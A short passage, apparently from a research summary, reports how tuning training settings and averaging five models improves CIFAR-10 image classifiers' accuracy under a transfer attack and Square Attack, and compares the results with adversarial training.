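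They also searched 100 combinations of training settings for a good compromise between resisting the two attacks. The best single CIFAR-10 model kept 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under Square Attack. Averaging the logits of five models, each trained on a separate part of the data, raised these to 62% and 44%. Adversarial training gave a single model about 68% under Square Attack, so tuning ordinary training settings is a much weaker defence, though it takes far less compute.
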